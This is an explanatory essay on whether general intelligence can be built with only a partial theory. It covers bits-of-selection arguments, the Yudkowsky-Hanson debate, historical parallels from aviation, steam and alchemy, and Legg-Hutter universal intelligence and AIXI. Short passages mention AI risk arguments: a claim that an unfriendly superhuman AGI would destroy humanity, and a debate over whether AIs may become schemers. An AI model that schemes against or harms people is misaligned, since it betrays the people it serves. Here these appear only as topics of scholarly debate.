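# Can general intelligence be found by engineering with only a partial theory?

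## What does it mean to call general intelligence a small target?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. People have this ability, so the same person can learn chess, plumbing and a second language. A "human-level" system would perform about as well as people do, on about as wide a range of tasks. The mid-twentieth-century founders of artificial intelligence wanted to build such machines. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the foundations of the subject, Wang and Goertzel describe how early attempts such as the General Problem Solver fell short and how most researchers then turned to narrower problems. A minority kept the original aim, now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

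Researchers disagree about whether they must understand how intelligence works before they can expect to build it. On the theory-first view, they must. Others think a partial theory is enough, provided that the system can learn. A partial theory is a set of principles that narrow the choice of designs and predict some results, without deriving a working design or fully explaining why it works. One argument for the theory-first view is that hardly any of the programs one could write are intelligent, so nobody should expect to find one without knowing where to look. Whether general intelligence would be safe once found is a separate question.

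### Fractions and bits

A design space is the set of all designs under consideration, such as all programs of a given length. The target region is the set of designs in that space that have general intelligence. Calculating what fraction of the space this region takes up requires a measure, which is a rule that gives each design a weight. The simplest measure for a finite space gives every design the same weight.

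Suppose a space holds 1,024 designs and exactly one of them works. Under equal weights the region's fraction is 1/1,024. Ten yes-or-no answers, each of which halves the designs still in play, would single it out, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The region therefore takes 10 bits of selection. In general, if *p* is the region's fraction,

bits of selection = log₂(1/*p*).

If four of the designs worked, *p* would be 1/256 and the figure would be 8 bits. The figure depends as much on how the designs are weighted as on how many work. A measure that puts half of the weight on the single working design makes *p* equal to 1/2, so the same region takes only 1 bit. Plain counting fails in an infinite space, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a measure has to replace it.

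The formula comes from information theory, where Claude Shannon used it in 1948 to measure how much information an event of probability *p* carries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group, used it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to measure how strongly a process steers the world. He counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the process achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the logarithm. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), he applied the idea to a Toyota Corolla. The car contains about 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements is a car of any kind. He added that nailing randomly sawn boards together will not produce even a wooden wagon.

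A design can occupy a tiny fraction of its design space and still be built, as Corollas are. It can even be within reach of people who know their craft but not the theory behind it. Carpenters built wagons for thousands of years before anyone had a science of mechanics. The number of bits measures how small a target is, not how hard it is to hit. When a commenter raised this, Yudkowsky replied that he was only trying to "integrate over a measure, not describe the structure of the space". For example, finding one design among 1,024 takes ten questions if each question can rule out half of the remaining designs, but about 500 tests on average if designs can only be tested one at a time.

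The region also has a blurry edge. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) uses two definitions of intelligence, Goertzel's "achieving complex goals in complex environments" and Muehlhauser's "efficient cross-domain optimization". Neither includes a threshold, so anyone who wants to estimate the region's relative size must first decide how much ability is enough.

### Program, architecture, parameters

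Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to the next units. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training is the process of setting them. A computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, and works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. Then it moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. This procedure is gradient descent. In symbols,

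θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ is the list of parameters, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step.

"Design" can therefore mean any of three things:

- The program or learning algorithm: the rules by which the system changes in response to data, such as gradient descent.
- The architecture: the plan of the network, meaning how many units it has and which connect to which.
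- The trained parameters: the particular numbers that training leaves behind.

People write the learning algorithm and choose the architecture, but they don't write the parameters. *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, a short research statement on the discussion site LessWrong, contrasts letting gradient descent "grow" intelligence with designing its algorithms directly. It favours direct design because people could reason about the resulting system. This is a safety motive, not a prediction that growing intelligence would fail.

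The level matters because a target can be small at one level and large at another. A network with a billion parameters, each stored as 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Suppose only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ makes the network competent, but gradient descent reaches a competent setting from half of all random starting points. Picking out the target region among parameter settings then takes 1,000 bits, while a builder who already has that algorithm and architecture needs about two tries. The machine searches the parameters, which leaves the builder the much smaller problem of choosing the algorithm and architecture.

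Computer scientists have long treated learning as search. As *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* recounts, Mitchell proposed in the early 1980s that a program learning to classify things is searching a space of hypotheses, and Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, described machine learning as a whole as search. This work does not settle how much of the search the builder does.

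### The two arguments

Spelled out, the small-target argument goes like this:

1. The space of possible designs is enormous.
2. Designs with human-level general intelligence fill only an extremely small fraction of it.
3. A search without information about where those designs lie will almost certainly miss them in any feasible number of attempts.
4. Only an understanding of how intelligence works can supply enough of that information.
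5. So a theory is needed before anyone can expect to succeed.

The whole chain of reasoning is hard to attribute to anyone. The physicist David Deutsch accepts something close to its conclusion in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He thinks developing AGI requires philosophical progress first. Without Karl Popper's theory of knowledge, in which minds learn by guessing and criticising their guesses, he thinks one cannot even begin to work out what an AGI program must do. But he does not reach this conclusion by counting designs. He finds it plausible that a single idea is missing, since whatever humans have and apes lack must come from the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

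Peter Voss, in *All you need for Intelligence is... What?*, describes current AI work as a search, "stumbling blindly around design space" because it lacks an understanding of human intelligence, but he doesn't estimate how small the target region is. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith require even more understanding. According to Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they hold that AGI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport objects that they have shown this to be impossible only in practice and only with current mathematics. The strong form of the small-target argument, in which the region is extremely small and only a full theory can reach it, thus combines a claim about size that comes mainly from Yudkowsky's way of counting with a demand for theory from writers who made no such count.

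The opposing view, in the same form:

1. The space is enormous, and the target region may well be a very small part of it.
2. A partial theory already excludes most of the space.
3. A system that learns by acting in a world, and that changes its own knowledge and methods as it goes, gains further information that its builders never had to supply.
4. Builders can test early systems and keep the changes that help.
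5. So a partial theory, together with learning and experiment, can be enough.

Ben Goertzel, who led the AGI company Novamente, is the best-known defender of this position. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, he called probability theory useful but not all-powerful, and he expected teaching his system to matter as much as programming it. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that he wanted to let "experiment and theory grow together".

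Either side could grant premises 1 to 3 of the small-target argument, and neither proposes to do without theory. Wang and Goertzel write that every AGI project, however pragmatic, rests on some ideas about what intelligence is. The two sides disagree about premise 4, and their disagreement is easier to state in bits. If it takes *B* bits to pick out the region and theory supplies *T* of them, learning and experiment must supply the other *B* − *T*. Theory-first writers are committed to saying that this remainder must be small, while their opponents think it can be very large.

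### The dot in the map of minds

Much of the intuition behind premise 2 comes from a picture drawn for another purpose. The idea of a space of minds goes back at least to Aaron Sloman's "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984). *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) later equated all minds with software, which makes the space a space of programs. The familiar diagram is in Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). It shows the space of minds as a sphere, with all humans in a tiny dot because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, perhaps much smarter but still people in some sense. A wider volume holds the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the sphere is minds in general. The sphere lies within a larger space of optimization processes, which include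 natural selection.

Yudkowsky argued that a generalisation about every mind that a trillion bits or fewer can specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same point with a billion yes-or-no design choices. Arbital places the page under the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any goal. LessWrong's entry *mind design space* uses the dot to warn readers against expecting human emotions or senses in a random alien or AI. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked a related argument, from the wide variety of goals a scheming AI could have to the conclusion that AIs might well become schemers.

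These are mostly claims about what minds want and what they are like. They have little bearing on how hard a mind is to find, because everything inside the sphere is already a mind. Suppose that 64 of the 1,024 designs in the earlier example are minds, and one of those is human. Picking out the human mind from the other minds takes 6 bits (1 in 64), but picking out any mind from all the designs takes only 4 bits (1 in 16). The diagram illustrates only the 6 bits. If anything, it should encourage AGI builders, since it implies that the human way of being intelligent is one among a great many.

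### A mind picked at random

In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, who by then headed the Singularity Institute, Goertzel recalled hearing the goals version of the argument from Anna Salamon when she gave a guest lecture in 2010 to a course he and his father taught at Rutgers University. In his paraphrase, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she answered that a mind drawn at random from the space of possible minds would have practically no chance of being friendly to people. He replied that this was irrelevant, since nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others meant to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. As he tells it, Salamon fell back on the point that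 some risk remained and the stakes were high.

This is Goertzel's recollection, and Muehlhauser accepted it only on the condition that it was correct. Muehlhauser did concede that nobody had published an argument for the Institute's position that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, granted that human-friendly minds seem to be a small fraction of possible minds, but repeated that a mind humans engineer and teach "is not random".

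He was talking about friendliness, but the answer carries over to competence. Let μ(T) be the fraction of all designs that fall inside the target region, with each design weighted equally, and let q(T) be the chance that a design engineers actually produce falls inside it. Counting designs gives μ(T), but success depends on q(T), which equals μ(T) only if engineers pick blindly. Suppose some sound principles exclude 1,008 of 1,024 designs and keep the one that works. A blind pick from the remaining 16 succeeds one time in 16, so a theory too weak to identify the right design still supplies 6 of the 10 bits needed to find it. Engineers also have an advantage with competence that they lack with friendliness, because they can usually see when a system fails to solve a problem and change it accordingly.

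However, a search that isn't random can still be badly aimed. If the principles are wrong and the working design is among the 1,008 they exclude, q(T) falls to zero, and the engineers would have had a better chance searching at random. Wang and Goertzel themselves warn that it is "rarely possible to correct a theoretical mistake by a technical remedy". Deutsch and Voss believe that AI research has made this kind of mistake. They complain more that researchers are searching hard in the wrong part of the space than that they are searching at random.

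## Why might a theory have to come first?

Premise 4 of the small-target argument holds that only an understanding of intelligence can guide the search. Its best-known defence comes from a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. In *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson (2008) understood Yudkowsky to believe that existing AI designs are so poor that they would take an eternity to get good at improving themselves, and that success will come from deep insights from hard mathematical thinking. Yudkowsky gave his own reasons that December in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*.

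### Five ways to skip the theory

The essay lists five common proposals for building AI:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best available neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the internet to grow so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
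4. Scan a human brain in fine detail and duplicate it part by part.
5. Rerun natural selection on an enormous computer.

Yudkowsky wrote that all five are ways to convince yourself that you can build an AI without understanding exactly how intelligence works, but he added that this belief isn't necessarily false. He said that copying the brain and evolving a mind "will eventually work" given enough time and resources, although evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. He didn't say the same of the other three.

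That concession weakens the theory-first view considerably. If blind selection can find general intelligence with enough computing power, theory is not the only possible source of the bits of selection, and premise 4 is false as it stands. The remaining claim is that without theory, the search takes so much computing power that nobody should expect to finish it soon.

The essay opens with a conversation between Yudkowsky and a nontechnical man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about the observer's mind, so it can't be what makes the network work. This is correct, but a network can still work for reasons its builders don't know. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a reader made this objection, pointing out that machine learning "routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand"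 and that these beat other methods. Yudkowsky also told the man that someone who did build an AI this way could not predict that it would do anything good. That worry is about safety and would apply even if the method worked perfectly.

His main comparison is with alchemy. Most alchemists, he supposed, did not see themselves as lacking chemistry. They memorised libraries of things one could do with acid and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was very difficult to make. He thought AI researchers likewise mistake a problem they don't understand for one that is merely big, and imagine hitting it with "a really big rock". One acquaintance insisted to him that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars. In chemistry, the work became much easier once scientists gained insight. So he proposed, as a test, that anyone with an AI design should be able to explain step by step how its operations lead to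 intelligence, without pointing to humans as an example. Neither the researchers who built AI out of logical rules nor their rivals, the connectionists, who favoured neural networks, could do this. He concluded that such builders had "no right to expect their AIs to work".

This is a judgement about whether people had good reason to expect success, and people sometimes succeed without one. For example, someone who drills for oil without a survey has no good reason to expect to find any, but occasionally does.

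Hanson replied in the comments that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that mastering such a system means mastering its details. He expanded on this in a 2010 post about cities. One analysis valued the land in and around New York at $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people have organised the place. Yet nobody understands at a deep level why it works so well. People improved it by getting a lot of small things right, and Hanson expected minds to improve in the same way. If he is right, there is no compact theory of intelligence to find, and it makes no sense to demand that builders find one first.

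He also asked how often powerful insights turn up and how many of them AI would need. The record discouraged him, because he saw in it "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time. Yudkowsky had a point, since rare insights would make the theory-first programme slow without making theory any less necessary. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate how often such insights occur using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should be about nine years away. For an advance as large as deep learning, the training of networks with many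 layers, the same rule gives sixteen years. Each estimate is based on a single past event, so neither is very reliable.

### One wrong number

Another reason Yudkowsky doubted that tinkering would succeed is that the parts of a mind depend on one another. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts on five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Many of the parts do nothing useful by themselves. Similarly, a heart is useful because it supplies oxygen to the rest of the body, which can't survive without it.

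He used the eye as an example. Suppose that separate genes produce the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each gene independently occurs in 20 per cent of a population. The chance that someone has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. He was explaining why all members of a species share the same complex organs, but the same calculation applies to any design whose parts must all be right at once. If a builder has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 100 such parts right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

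When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky compared designing a mind to dialling a telephone number. Dialling 90 per cent of his number correctly, he said, "does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky". Similarly, he argued, 90 per cent of a human design might not give you 90 per cent of a scientist. He offered chimpanzees as an indication, since they are close to humans in design but do no science.

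The example is a good one because a telephone gives the caller no hints. Finding a ten-digit number by trial takes about five billion calls on average. If the telephone clicked whenever a digit was right, it would take at most ten tries per digit, or a hundred in all. So the argument depends more on whether a builder can tell when some parts of a mind are right than on how many parts there are.

Hanson accepted the argument for one technology, brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer. He said that an almost correct emulation doesn't work, while a correct one works as well as the person. He was more sceptical of the argument about chimpanzees, because he thought humans had pulled ahead by living together in a functioning society and passing on what they learned. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees raised in human surroundings have not become scientists.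 This is evidence that a chimpanzee brain lacks something, but it doesn't show whether it lacks one crucial part or many small ones.

The telephone analogy is also less apt because a digit is either right or wrong, whereas most parts of a machine or an animal can be somewhat bad and still do their job, as a weak heart still pumps blood. Yudkowsky himself had written in 2002 that the right set of parts, even in crude form, might work together as "a complete but imbecilic mind" and provide a framework for further development. On that account, a builder has to include every essential part but need not get any of them nearly right, and can test and improve the mind once it runs.

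A later essay, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that general intelligence is binary, so a system either has it or doesn't. Its author, who disclaims speaking for Yudkowsky, compares it to Turing-completeness, which lets a computing system carry out any computation that any other can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness is much less capable. But the essay also says it "doesn't take much" to make a system Turing-complete. General intelligence could likewise be binary and still be common among possible designs, or easy to find by accident, so the binary claim does not by itself show that a theory has to come first.

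The 2002 paper is also evidence against Hanson's picture of a quest for one brilliant idea. In it, Yudkowsky called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that a single discovery would explain everything, as a unifying equation can in physics. He wanted a theory of which parts a mind needs and how they fit together. That is closer to Hanson's mass of details than it seems from the 2008 exchange, though Yudkowsky still thought people could work it out on paper in advance.

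### Architecture and content

Hanson's other main reply was that the debate gave too much attention to architecture, by which he meant a system's most important and least modular features, and too little to content, the many small pieces that fill it. His example was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers can use. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. By Hanson's account, Lenat concluded from it that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people should therefore enter knowledge by hand until a program knows enough to read and ask questions for itself.

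Yudkowsky thought Cyc hopeless. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with meaningless labels and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as well as before, but Cyc would have labels linked only to one another, with nothing connecting them to Paris or France. Hanson answered that if someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a new random one, you couldn't hold a conversation either.

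Yudkowsky's 2002 paper illustrates the same mistake with a parable about researchers who don't know how addition works and try to build an adding machine by entering every sum as a separate fact. For two 32-bit numbers, the table needs 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries, or about eighteen billion billion. A short rule for adding digits and carrying would replace the whole table. Without that rule, the researchers set up internet projects to collect more sums and blame their failures on slow computers.

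This analogy is a strong argument against entering facts by hand, but a weaker one for theory, because a program can also learn the rule from examples. Yudkowsky came close to saying this when he called the analogy partly unfair, since the regularities in a table of sums would be "real, noticeable by simple and computationally feasible means". If a learning program can notice them, researchers never need to know the rule themselves.

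Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and compared it to trying to build a cell or a developed economy that way. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data, Hanson said that it does, but that its genes also carry a great deal of information about which patterns to expect, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it things. He used "content" to mean anything that helps a system focus its attention well, including such built-in expectations. Yudkowsky largely agreed with this description, but he expected an AI to start with less built in and to work out more for itself as it ran.

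By the end of this exchange, the two mostly disagreed about proportions. Hanson's position does not require anyone to understand intelligence, only to find some way for a machine to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", such as typing it in, as Lenat did.

### What the Wright brothers knew

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* argues that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. You need a concept of aerodynamic lift, so that you can see how something can fly without being much like a bird. The history of the aeroplane is documented well enough to test this argument.

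The Wrights did start with such a concept. In 1899 they wrote to the Smithsonian Institution, which sent them technical papers. These contained an equation for lift, which NASA gives as

L = k × V² × A × c_L.

L is the lift in pounds, V is the speed of the air in miles per hour, and A is the area of the wing in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, k, is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on one square foot of flat plate directly facing it. The lift coefficient, c_L, is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The equation shows how lift grows with speed and area, but it doesn't explain why a wing lifts, and k and c_L have to be measured.

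Both numbers caused problems. Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the Wrights used 0.005 because the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had used it. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, others had derived this value from a paper by the engineer John Smeaton, and nobody had questioned it for almost 150 years. The brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. According to NASA, it produced a third of the lift that Lilienthal's data predicted.

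The Wrights calculated from their own flights that k was closer to 0.0033 (the modern value is 0.00326). Since lift is proportional to k, this correction reduces the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165. The actual lift was only about a third of the original prediction, or 83 pounds, so the lift coefficient must also have been about half what they had assumed. Lilienthal's measurements were right for his own short, elliptical wings but wrong for the long, rectangular wings the Wrights had built.

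In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wright brothers write that they set out "with absolute faith in the existing scientific data" but ended by casting it aside. They concluded that everyone in the field, themselves included, had been "groping in the dark". In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and a balance that compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate. From thousands of possible combinations of curvature, thickness and outline, they chose nearly 50 surfaces that differed in ways likely to show what caused good and bad performance. They measured each surface at every 2.5 degrees from 0 to 45, which comes to about 950 readings. With the new tables, they found it easy to design wings. They made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902, and on 17 December 1903 they flew under power for 12 seconds and, later the same day, for 59.

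The Wright brothers had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but after a century of use the engineers had only rules of thumb, and the brothers could not afford a long series of experiments. So they argued for months until they understood how a propeller works, and then designed one from calculation alone. It turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. This is the best case in their story for the theory-first view, because theory took the place of experiments.

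A theory that derives a wing's lift from its shape came later. Frederick Lanchester published the main idea in 1907, and Ludwig Prandtl worked it out mathematically in 1918 and 1919. The theory explains how a wing's span and outline affect its lift, an effect the Wrights had discovered when Lilienthal's tables did not correctly predict the lift of their gliders.

Flight therefore supports Yudkowsky's remark about birds but not his stronger demand that builders understand exactly how their machine works. The Wrights' partial theory contained an error, which they found because a glider with a third of the expected lift still glided more than 300 feet and let them measure the shortfall. They also wrote that their reading had kept them from many efforts that "would have been hopeless".

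### Steam and gold

The steam engine preceded its theory by much longer. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and condensed it with a jet of cold water, so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the resulting partial vacuum. Smeaton, after whom the coefficient is named, later nearly doubled the engine's efficiency by varying one feature of a model at a time. In 1765 James Watt realised that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after each cooling, and thought of condensing it in a separate vessel. Sadi Carnot did not ask what limits all heat engines until 1824, and thermodynamics took its modern form around 1850.

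An engine builder could get a lot wrong and still make a useful engine. Under Carnot's limit, no engine can turn more than 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K), that is about 21 per cent. Newcomen's engine managed about 1 per cent or less, and mine owners still bought it. Its builders did have a partial theory. Experimenters had known for half a century how hard the atmosphere presses on a vacuum, which explained the push on the piston, but the theory covered almost nothing about heat.

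Alchemists had at least as much patience and far more time, but they never made gold. An atom is gold because it has 79 protons in its nucleus. Lead has 82, and chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons outside the nucleus, so no procedure using furnaces, acids and salts could turn lead into gold. Better records or a bigger furnace would not have helped. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other elements in particle accelerators, at a cost far above its price.

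Alchemists did much better when their target existed. They learned to distil alcohol and make strong acids, and in 1669 Hennig Brand found phosphorus while looking for the Philosopher's Stone in urine. An essay in Nautilus credits their successes to strict control and careful records, which made up for not knowing what their materials were. It calls the present "the pre-chemistry era of AI".

These cases differ mainly in that the methods people were using could produce mine pumps and aeroplanes but not gold. The amount of theory or effort does not separate them very well. They also differ in whether people could measure partial progress. A Newcomen engine with a leaking piston still raised some water, so its builders could see whether a change had helped, and the Wrights could cheaply compare sheet-metal wings on a balance. An alchemist who had come no closer to gold had nothing to measure,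 and often could not tell real progress from a yellow alloy.

For intelligence, the first two conditions are partly questions of fact about particular systems: whether a cruder mind performs measurably worse than a better one, and how much each trial costs. The third, whether the search is in a place where it could succeed, is harder to settle. Human beings prove that general intelligence is physically possible, but that doesn't show that a given method can produce it, just as the existence of gold didn't show that anyone could make it in a furnace. Deutsch and Voss's complaint that AI researchers are searching in the wrong place is strongest here, because experiments there would keep failing and researchers might never learn why. But the comparison with alchemy gives no reason to think the complaint is right. Alchemy failed for a specific reason, and anyone who uses it to argue against a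 method of building AI needs to give a corresponding reason why that method would fail.

### From neural networks in 2008 to grown AIs in 2025

The first of Yudkowsky's five proposals, combining brain-sized computing power with the best available neural network algorithms, is closest to what AI companies later did. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* firmly claims that people who lack insight have no grounds for confidence in this method. It predicts less firmly that work without insight will be "difficult and tedious and annoying" and will probably disappoint, as earlier approaches had. It doesn't say when the method would fail or name a task that such a network could never perform.

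Yudkowsky was more specific in his 2002 paper, where he wrote that neural networks "are not generally intelligent but they are generically intelligent". He said they can learn any problem whose fitness gradient is shallow enough for the available computing power, which roughly means that a long series of small improvements leads to a solution. He added that such standalone algorithms are no substitute for intelligence. But by his own account, a network could learn general intelligence if small improvements lead all the way to it and computers become fast enough to make them.

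The view has since changed. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with a long online supplement. Its page *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* grants that the field has advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs, after attempts to understand intelligence "met with years of dead ends and stagnation". Growing here means setting the parameters by gradient descent, and *Resources for Chapter 2*, also in the supplement, stresses that the products are unlike traditional handcrafted software. Another page answers "No" to the question of whether experts understand what goes on inside them.

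Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that people can understand intelligence in principle, and they give four reasons:

- Claims that science will never explain something have a very poor record. Lord Kelvin was still defending a "vital principle" in living things in 1903.
- Intelligence shows regularities. More or less the same genes that gave people brains for chipping handaxes gave them brains that could design nuclear reactors, so evolution did not have to solve each task separately.
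- Human minds have structure that current models miss. Your mother can predict what you will do better than the best formal model of the brain can, and some people with amnesia tell the same joke in the same words again and again.
- Researchers have made some progress already. They can say precisely what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, for example by the length of the shortest program that expresses it, and they understand Deep Blue completely.

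The regularities are the strongest of these, since a mind that needed a new principle for every task could hardly have coped with reactors. They suggest that there is something to understand, but not that the explanation is short or that people will find it before they build the machine. Deep Blue shows that a program can be both fully understood and superhuman, but it shows this only for chess. A measure of simplicity helps define good reasoning, but doesn't explain how to build something that reasons well with a real computer's time and memory. According to the supplement, ChatGPT might stay hard to understand even after decades of study, and there may be no short and complete description of how it works.

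In 2008 the comparison with alchemy explained why people who lacked the theory had no right to expect a working AI. The book now uses it to make a point about alignment. According to *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" is about how AI companies approach the problem of aligning a superintelligence, which means getting it to want what people want. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that large technology companies are building software they don't understand and that disaster will follow if they continue. That warning only makes sense if the companies can build a working AI without the theory.

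## How could partial theory and embodied learning be enough?

People who think they can build general intelligence without fully understanding it still start from some theory, and part of that theory is exact. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have worked out how an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would behave. No real machine can do what this learner does, so the theory's practical value depends on how much searching it saves people who build with ordinary computers.

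### An ideal learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that would output the data seen so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then predicts the next item by combining the programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

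*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates Occam's razor with a test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and then 58. Suppose the shortest program for the simple rule takes 10 bits and the shortest program for the longer formula takes 30. Solomonoff's method then favours 10 over 58 as the next number by 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one.

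Legg and Hutter wanted to measure how well an agent acts as well as how well it predicts. In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

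The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
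- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but three environments are enough to show how it works. "Hold" rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time. "Switch", one of Legg and Hutter's examples, rewards it only when its action differs from the previous one. The third environment is chess. A one-step learner keeps track of which action has earned the best rewards, a two-step learner also takes its previous action into account, and a chess machine can only play chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented.

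| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | One-step learner | Two-step learner | Chess machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Switch | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Υ | | | 0.144 | 0.169 | 0.001 |

The one-step learner's score is 0.9/8 + 0.5/16 = 0.144. The chess machine comes last even though it plays perfectly, because chess is a single complicated environment with little weight. The real rules of chess take far more than 10 bits, which would lower the machine's score further. Legg and Hutter rank the corresponding agents in the same order, with Deep Blue as the chess machine.

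AIXI, an agent Hutter defined a few years earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience and weights each by 2^(−K(μ)). It then works out every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that its performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

### Why AIXI is not a design

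Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. To know that a program is the shortest one that works, you have to know whether each shorter program will ever finish, and no general procedure can determine that. Even a machine that had all the values of K would face too many possible futures to evaluate. With four possible actions and four possible responses per turn, the next 20 turns could go 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, different ways.

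The measure is hard to use even as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is only "asymptotically computable", so a tester can get closer to the true score with more computation but never calculate it exactly. They wanted a precise definition because they thought the field could not reliably measure progress without one.

The weights are also open to dispute. K depends on the programming language, although changing the language changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable languages. Goertzel and Monroe (2017), in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, reply that real minds deal with medium-sized problems, where the choice of language still matters. A 20-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision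 Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

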